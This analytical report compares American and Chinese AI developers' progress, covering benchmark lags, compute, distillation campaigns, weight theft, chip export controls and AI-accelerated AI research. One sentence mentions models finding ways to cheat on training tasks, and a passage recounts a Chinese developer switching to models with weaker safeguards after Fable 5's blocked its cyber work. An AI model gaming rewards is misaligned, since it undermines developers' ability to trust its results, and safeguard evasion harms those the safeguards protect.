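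Private tests have problems too, and these can make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a faulty setup there can lower the score. Some closed developers have also had access to benchmarks that count as private. OpenAI, for example, had access to many FrontierMath problems.

Not every private test shows a long lag. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a fully private benchmark of office work, in which models search thousands of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. Moonshot's model Kimi K3 scored 1543, second only to Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. These are Elo ratings, and on the usual Elo scale Fable 5's 31-point lead means it would win about 54% of comparisons with Kimi K3. Kimi K3 needed nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than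 Claude Opus 4.8. The lag depends on the kind of task as well as on whether the questions are secret. Moonshot can prepare a model for office work without seeing the test, but preparing one for new research mathematics is much harder.

### Unreleased models hide part of the lead

Published estimates of the lag between developers start from release dates, so they leave out the time when developers use their best models internally before selling them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch on 7 April. The public could not use Fable 5, which scores about the same as Mythos Preview, until 9 June.

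Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on the same day as the limited launch of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.1 scores 149.9 on the ECI, which was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model then on general sale, and about 11 points behind Mythos Preview.

The effect on a lag in months is smaller, because Chinese developers also hold models back before release and only the difference in delay counts. If an American developer holds a model for three months and a Chinese developer holds its own for one, the true lag is two months longer than the published one. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

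scaling01 also suggested in July that China seemed to be catching up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back much stronger models, including GPT-6, and that their release would end the talk of catching up. On the Intelligence Index this did not happen at once, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra in October. But scaling01 had already rejected that index as a measure of general ability. How much capability the leaders hold back also changes from month to month, so no fixed correction will work.

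Unreleased models matter most for research, because a developer can use them for months to build the next models while customers and rivals have nothing as good.

### Followers are closer than their compute suggests

With the growth rates used earlier, the naive formula gives these lags for Pilz and Khan's estimates:

| Comparison | Compute ratio | Naive lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Seed | 5 | 8 months |
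| Top five American and top five Chinese developers | 10 (6–18) | 11 months (9–14) |
| OpenAI and DeepSeek | 51 | 19 months |

The average lag of seven months on the ECI is shorter than the 11 months that the formula gives for a tenfold compute ratio. Adding a month or two for unreleased models would bring it to eight or nine, and the lags on private tests are about as long. Given how uncertain the compute ratio is, the formula's estimate is reasonably close for the two countries as a whole.

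DeepSeek has been closer to the frontier than its compute would suggest. With a fiftieth of OpenAI's compute, it would be expected to trail by more than a year and a half. But when DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025, it was seven and a half months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where OpenAI's o3 had scored slightly higher that April. On the UK AI Security Institute's narrow cyber tests, DeepSeek's next major model, V4-Pro, scored between closed models from August and November 2025.

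The observed lag is shorter than the naive one partly because OpenAI uses much of its compute for customers and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5 and that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2, a ratio of about 16. Using this ratio lowers the naive lag to 13 months, which is still well above the observed lag.

Selection effects explain some of the rest. The Chinese lag is measured using the best model from any Chinese developer, and which developer leads changes over time. If several companies try different methods, the luckiest or most skilful will do better than a formula predicts for an average one. The same is true of American developers, but they already have enough compute to be near the front. DeepSeek may also benefit from ideas and outputs that spread from the leaders.

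### When more compute did not bring the best model

Training compute and rank can be compared directly for a few models, though Epoch AI calls several of its compute estimates speculative. The comparison is fair only between models of about the same age. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores about 20 points higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with a fifth of the training compute, because methods improved so much in between.

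| Model | Developer | Date | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 144.6 |

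These scores come from one version of Epoch AI's data. A later version reverses the last two, with DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5 and Qwen3-Max at 144.9, so their order is uncertain. In both versions, DeepSeek's model scored about as high as Alibaba's with less than a third of the training compute.

xAI used about ten times as much compute for Grok 3 as Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Grok 3 scored 3 points lower on the ECI. If 14 ECI points correspond to an 11.8-fold increase in effective compute, as the growth rates imply, Anthropic got about 18 times as much effective compute from each operation. The same calculation for Grok 4 and GPT-5 gives OpenAI a factor of about 12. Both factors are crude because they assume that the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. They also leave out the compute used for experiments, and OpenAI may well have used more of it than xAI.

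Still, compute did much to help xAI catch up. Musk founded the company in 2023, and only two years later its Grok 4 model was about level with OpenAI's o3.

In 2022 Google had its own AI chips, had invented the Transformer, and had built a chatbot called LaMDA. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March, and Google didn't announce a comparable model, Gemini Ultra, until December 2023. Google's largest language model of 2022, PaLM, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is eight times as high, so OpenAI put more compute into a single model than Google had, despite being the smaller company.

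Google later regained the lead with Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest ECI score when it came out in November 2025. By July 2026, Google was behind the best Chinese developers on the Intelligence Index, according to scaling01. On the ECI, however, Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 156.3, slightly above the estimate for Kimi K3.

Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, one of the largest collections in the world. Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Meta postponed the largest version. Zuckerberg then spent billions of dollars on staff for a new laboratory. The laboratory released Muse Spark in April 2026. It scores 155.1 on the ECI, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had passed two months earlier. On another test, the Intelligence Index, Meta's later Muse Wonder scored below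 Kimi K3.1 Pro.

ByteDance's Seed has ten times as much compute as DeepSeek in Pilz and Khan's projection. But scaling01 left it out of a comparison of four Chinese frontier developers, choosing Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. ByteDance publishes the parameters of few of its best models, so outsiders test them less, and Seed may be better than its reputation. Alibaba's results are easier to compare. It released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max on the same day that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. Qwen scores 150.2 and Kimi 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error, so Alibaba had no clear lead despite its much larger budget.

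### Why compute did not decide the order

The simplest explanation is that a company's total compute is a poor guide to how much it puts into its best model. Google and Meta need AI chips to rank videos, posts and advertisements. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, one of its main rivals. ByteDance needs compute for recommendations in its apps and for a very popular chatbot. Google also divided its research between Google Brain and DeepMind, which trained separate language models, until it merged them in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Dividing compute in these ways explains Google's slow start fairly well. It cannot explain why xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, scored below a model that used a tenth as much.

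A missed change of training method is a better explanation for xAI's case. From September 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, models that do not reason this way have improved by 6 ECI points a year, against 14 for the best models. A developer that kept to the old method for a year would fall about 8 points behind, as far as if it had a quarter of its rival's effective compute. xAI's own results support this explanation, because Grok 3 mini, a smaller model tested with a high level of reasoning, scored 140.7, two points above the full Grok 3. Llama 4 also lacked this kind of reasoning when it came out, seven months after OpenAI had introduced it.

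Developers can recover from such a mistake, and having more compute makes recovery quicker. xAI and Meta still had their chips, and both later built reasoning models and moved closer to the front.

The effects of management and talent are harder to isolate. Meta improved after it replaced much of its AI leadership, but it was also buying more chips and could learn from what other developers had published in the meantime. Google's merger changed both its management and how concentrated its compute was. Talent also depends partly on compute, because a developer with few chips may lose the people who could have made the best use of them. Wang notes that the chance to use far more compute is one reason many Chinese researchers move to the United States.

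Differences in efficiency between companies can be as large as a tenfold difference in compute. One badly run American developer could easily fall behind one well-run Chinese developer. But China would take the lead only if every leading American developer fell behind at about the same time. If each of five developers had an even chance of wasting its advantage in a given year, independently of the others, all five would do so in the same year about once in 32 years. The real chances are not independent, since developers copy one another's methods and may all overlook the same idea. Still, having several developers gives a country some protection against a bad decision by any one of them, which it would lose if it pooled its chips in a single project.

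## How do developers with less compute keep up?

In late 2025 DeepSeek was less than eight months behind OpenAI with perhaps a fiftieth of the compute. A follower like DeepSeek can invent better algorithms, copy other developers' ideas, train on the outputs of stronger models, or steal. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI examines whether each of the first three helps the follower more than the leader. If a technique makes both developers twice as efficient, the one with a tenth of the compute still has a tenth of the effective compute. The essay concludes that only training on a stronger model's outputs clearly favours the follower, and that all three together probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

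### Inventing better algorithms

Copying mainly helps a follower catch up. The follower needs its own discoveries to overtake the leader, and Chinese developers have made some important ones. Several concern attention, the part of a language model that computes how each piece of a text relates to the others. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation that standard attention requires. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the chip analyst Brendan Burke, who credits Chinese developers with making these calculations about ten times simpler. Burke thinks they found a way to do this because they were short of compute.

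If attention accounted for 30% of the cost of a training run, making it ten times cheaper would cut the total by 27%. The saving is greater when a model works with very long texts, which helps explain why Chinese models are cheap to use. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones.

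The leaders can use these algorithms too. DeepSeek describes its methods in papers and lets anyone download its models, so OpenAI and Google can apply whatever works to much larger training runs. They publish far less about their own methods. A follower could also keep its methods secret, but the leader would still have more compute for experiments, and some algorithms work best in large training runs. A follower may well find the next big improvement first, but it would be unwise to count on that.

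### Copying the leader's ideas

A follower that copies an idea avoids paying for the failed experiments that led to it. It can learn about the idea from papers and gossip, hire people who worked on it, or work backwards from what the leader's product does. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to make a company spend heavily on reproducing it.

Epoch AI gives an example from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but at first revealed only the outline of its design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold took roughly half as much compute to train.

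Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek released its R1 model about four months after OpenAI introduced o1, the first model of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and o1 about ten times as many, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

Copying still leaves a delay. Even if a follower understood a new model completely on the day of its release, it would have to train its own, which might take three months. In practice, it also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they can't learn everything they need from the leaders.

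Leaders also copy from each other and from followers. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Researchers move in both directions between leaders and followers, and richer companies can usually pay them more. Economists have found that firms benefit substantially from each other's research. By one estimate, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value doesn't measure AI capability, but an effect of this size would not make up for having a tenth of the compute.

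A leader can slow the spread of its ideas by publishing less and paying its researchers enough to stay, but it can't hide what a product does once customers are using it.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. In its original form, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal all these probabilities, so a rival usually has to train on the text alone.

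The developer first collects prompts for the tasks it wants the student model to learn. It has the teacher model respond to them, preferably showing its reasoning, and throws out the bad responses. It then trains the student to predict the remaining responses token by token, as in pretraining. After that, it usually trains the student further with reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. This took about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, while pretraining uses trillions. The table gives the results that Epoch AI reports. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

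| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH scores alone overstate how much of R1's ability distillation preserves in a small model. The smallest model distilled from R1 has one twenty-fifth of its active parameters and reaches 86% of its score on MATH. On GPQA, the score falls from 71.5% for R1 to 33.8% for the smaller model. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%, which puts R1 46.5 points above guessing and the smaller model less than 9 points above it.

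A likely reason is that a small model can learn the steps of a mathematical argument from examples but has little room to store facts about chemistry and biology. OpenAI's small "mini" models, distilled from larger ones, also tend to do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge. A developer can make the problem worse by choosing prompts that resemble a well-known test, which raises the small model's score on that test much more than its general ability.

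### How much compute is distillation worth?

Distillation into the Qwen models reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more as measured by MATH, but only several-fold as measured by GPQA. Epoch AI uses two other cases to estimate the saving across many skills at once. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so distillation alone probably saved less than that. GPT-5-mini may have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people who compared the two models' answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The difference is larger on some benchmarks.

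The essay tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. If distillation made a follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would become a 3.3-fold one, and the lag would fall from 11 months to about six under the naive formula for calendar lag.

Chinese models are about seven months behind on the ECI, or up to nine with an allowance for unreleased models. By the same formula, lags of seven to nine months correspond to effective compute ratios of about 4 to 6.5. If the true compute ratio is 10, distillation and other ways of catching up have together multiplied Chinese developers' effective compute by about 1.5 to 2.5. But Pilz and Khan's range for the ratio runs from 6 to 18. At the low end, compute alone explains the lag, and at the high end the factor could be as large as four.

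### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused more companies and reported much larger numbers.

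| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | |
| Z.ai | | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the first campaigns, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He considered that enough to improve a model meaningfully after pretraining, but thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter for its next model. If Anthropic's count is right, DeepSeek was collecting more than 150,000 exchanges a day by July.

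However, the benefit doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of text. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 4 trillion tokens, while the corresponding training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Researchers have also often found that training a student model on a teacher's outputs made the student worse. Some of the exchanges weren't training examples. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to help build the environments in which its models practise, and Z.ai used it to grade and filter training data. Using Claude as a research assistant in this way may be worth as much to a company as the text.

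In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes their claim that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies also said distillation had let DeepSeek understate the cost of training its models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to its own scientific work. Just Security attributes China's gains in efficiency partly to engineering and partly to extracting American models' abilities.

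Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that copying other models' outputs matters much less than the Americans claim. Distilled text mostly gives a model a starting point for reasoning, and the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning. At that stage a model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use. Developers more often struggle with a shortage of varied practice tasks and with models that find ways to cheat on them. DeepSeek trained a working version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to start from, though this was less efficient and somewhat erratic.

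None of these sources is neutral. Anthropic sells the models in question and campaigns for chip controls, while Beren works at Zyphra, a developer that also distils from other companies' models. Their technical claims conflict less than their conclusions do. Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, suggests that distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. A few good examples get the model started, but it still needs a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning. If that is right, distillation saves a follower months in each new field but is not the main source of its ability.

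The timing of the campaigns fits this more modest view. Anthropic counted over ten times as many exchanges in its second report as in its first, yet the best open-weight models went from three months behind on the ECI in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July. Distillation on this scale evidently didn't let the followers catch up, but the evidence for the modest view is weak, because Anthropic may have got better at detecting distillation, and the followers might have fallen further behind without distillation as the leaders sped up.

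### Can a leader prevent distillation?

The surest way for a leading developer to prevent rivals from distilling its best model is to withhold it from general sale. Followers then have to distil the weaker models that are on general sale. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use.

Withholding a model is expensive, though, because a leader needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling access to its models. The American government briefly placed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026 and lifted them at the end of June. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

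A less drastic option is to keep selling the model but make it harder to distill. Anthropic bans accounts that it links to distillation, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity, and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning rather than the full reasoning. These measures have had some success. Z.ai tried to use Fable 5 to improve its own model's cyber skills, but gave up because Fable's safeguards got in the way. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to the best model of another American company, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Because followers can distill whichever good model is least protected, one company's precautions can do little to preserve the American lead as a whole.

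They can also switch quickly to new models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Uren points out that the campaigns depend on a grey market that also sells access to American models to Chinese students, professors and programmers. Some resellers keep their customers' exchanges with the models and sell them to AI developers. This market would still produce training data even if every Chinese AI developer stopped opening accounts.

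Withholding the strongest model may protect less than expected, because the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert reports that teams building open reasoning models have had great trouble switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. Open-weight models can also serve as teachers, and nobody can recall them once they are public. American developers train on their outputs too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling.

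If a leader managed to stop distillation, its rivals could instead pay people to write examples, though this costs more and is more trouble. American developers already spend billions of dollars on such examples through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, and Beren sees no shortage of suitable experts in China. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. By the naive formula, a follower that lost a method worth a factor of two in compute would fall about three and a half months further behind, but it would recover some of that time as it found substitutes.

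### Stealing weights and secrets

A model's weights are the parameters it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without training anything. Stealing the weights therefore helps followers far more than any other way of keeping up, while a leader gains little by stealing a weaker model.

A follower that stole the leader's weights would briefly have an equally good model, but it would still have less compute. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only a tenth as many copies at the same speed. By the naive formula, it would need 11 months to train an equally good model from scratch, and the leader would have a better one by then. It could do better by training the stolen model further, or by training new models on its outputs, since no one could cut off its access, but it would probably have to steal again to stay level.

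The accusations of distillation all concern models' outputs, not their weights. The known thefts from American developers have mostly involved secrets other than weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Those secrets described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. In 2023 a hacker read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.

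The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model also leaked onto the open internet in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. But Meta was already giving the model to outsiders, so this leak is very different from a company losing a model it guards. No theft of a leading closed model is publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a careful thief would try to keep it secret.

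In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood listed espionage alongside distillation and warned that such methods could eventually draw on substantial support from China's security services. A leader can limit who has access to its weights and watch for large transfers of data. Secrets are harder to protect than weights because many employees need to know them and can take them to their next job. Tight security also slows a company's researchers, so a leader that relies on fast research has a reason to accept some risk of theft.

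### Cutting off the chips

Governments can also widen the compute gap. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions (BIS, 2026).

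According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or several other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips at roughly 15,800 units each. That is far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Because officials fear that chips will be sent on to China, the rule also extends licence requirements to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

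Suppose a Chinese developer releases a major model every six months, then loses its rented chips and needs a year between releases. The longer interval alone would make its newest model three months older on average. Having less compute may delay it further. By the naive formula, halving a follower's compute adds about three and a half months to its lag, the same as losing a distillation method worth a factor of two.

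People disagree about whether chip controls also limit distillation. Anthropic argues that they do, because extracting a model's abilities on a large scale takes advanced chips. Lambert points out in Interconnects that buying a model's outputs is one of the few ways a company can get more computing power when it can't buy more chips, since the seller's chips generate the text. Both can be right, because a follower needs few chips to collect answers but a great many to train a large student model with reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to block distillation.

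Export controls on chips will weaken as China makes better chips of its own. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there depends on price as well as capability, so this doesn't show that Chinese chips can already support a model as good as the best American ones. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because China will struggle to expand chip production that quickly, but is much less certain about later years.

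## Does using AI to do AI research lengthen a lead?

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders while people did most of the research. If AI takes over that work, the developer with the best model also has the best researcher, and could build its next model before a follower matches its current one.

### The feedback loop

AI progress comes from more compute and from better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines software as everything except the chips: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and the tools that let a model work as an agent. Once AI can do all the work of improving software, each improvement provides better AI researchers, or more of them on the same chips, and they find further improvements. If this makes progress accelerate while the number of chips stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence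 explosion.

Diminishing returns counteract the feedback from using AI to do AI research, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, and let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. If r is 1, each doubling of research input takes as long as the one before, and efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. If r is 1.2, each doubling of research input raises efficiency 2.3-fold, and the next doubling of input takes 13% less time. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes 15% more time, and progress gradually slows.

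With r fixed at 1.2, an endless series of doublings would fit into less than eight times the length of the first. Real software must have some limit, so *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), also from Forethought, lowers r step by step until it reaches zero at a ceiling. The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. It draws the other inputs from wide ranges:

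| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 to 32 times (median 8) |
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 (median 1.2) |
| Room for software to improve before the ceiling | a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 |

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall AI progress, measured at the recent pace, fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten do. The paper attributes half of that recent progress to software, so three such years require six years' worth of software improvements. It describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers should not be given much weight. The estimates assume that AI has already automated all AI research, and that the company never pauses to check whether its new models are safe.

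### A constant lag and a growing gap

Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability four months after the leader. At 14 ECI points a year, the gap is about 5 points. The leader's model then becomes good enough to triple the speed of the leader's research. Four months later, the follower has an equally good model, and its research triples in speed too. The table measures progress in months at the old pace, starting from the leader's level when its research speeds up.

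| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 36 | 24 | 12 |

The lag stays at four calendar months, but it now represents a year of progress at the old pace, or 14 ECI points. The gap in progress stops growing once both developers work at the new speed, and it grows further only if the leader accelerates again. If the leader's pace doubled in the fourth month, to six times the old pace, the gap would reach 24 months of old-pace progress by the eighth month.

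A single tripling of research speed, even without an intelligence explosion, can therefore make a lead much more valuable while the lead lasts no longer than before.

### A follower with a tenth of the compute

A follower with far fewer chips would not match the leader's rate of progress. Two companies with very different amounts of compute can employ similar numbers of human researchers, but AI researchers run on chips, so a developer with a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many.

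Forethought's model combines labour L and compute for experiments C into a single research input, R = L^α × C^(1−α). If labour and compute matter equally, α is 0.5, and a follower with as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute has 0.1^0.5, or about 32%, of the leader's research input. After automation, the follower also has a tenth of the labour, so by this formula its research input falls to 10% of the leader's.

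Progress would slow by less than that, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. If the same slowdown applied here, the follower would speed up to 1.8 times the old pace, compared with three times for the leader. A year after the leader sped up, the gap would be about 22 months of progress instead of 12, and the calendar lag would have grown from four months to seven. The true effect is probably larger, because the interviewees imagined having less compute but the same number of colleagues.

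### If progress levels off

A ceiling on software progress would let followers close most of the gap. Suppose the leader reaches the ceiling after two years at triple speed, then improves only by adding chips, at half its original pace. A follower with equal compute reaches it four months later, when the leader has gained two more months' worth of progress. The gap has shrunk from 12 months of progress to two, although the calendar lag is still four months.

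The follower with a tenth of the compute would also end up with the same software as the leader, so only compute would separate them. By the naive formula, that difference is worth about 11 months of progress at the old pace. This is half the gap a year after the leader sped up, but more than the initial gap of four months. The follower had been close to the leader because good algorithms or copying made up for its lack of chips, which neither can do once both developers are at the ceiling.

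Forethought's range for the ceiling equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. At triple that pace, reaching it would take 2 to 5 years, so a leader could have a large advantage for a long time before the follower recovered.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI already speeds up a leading developer comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

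METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

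*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company will do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

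Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI.

For AI to double the overall rate of progress, it would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three to bring the total to four, so they must improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of three, or ninefold. Cotra estimates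 that the increase in labour would be equivalent to researchers working four to nine times as fast, which she raises to roughly ten because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate, but such reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, it criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

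Another possible explanation for the acceleration METR measured is that Anthropic was catching up with an earlier advance. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's rate of improvement on the public ECI showed a similar doubling in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

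A better training method used once should raise the pace to a new constant level, while a feedback loop should keep raising it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. However, the newest of those models raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is well within the margin of error and so doesn't settle which explanation is right.

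### OpenAI's loss and Claude's share of the work

METR used data on 13 models to calculate the sevenfold acceleration in the decline of OpenAI's pretraining loss. The falling loss means that the models predict OpenAI's code better, but it doesn't show who or what improved them.

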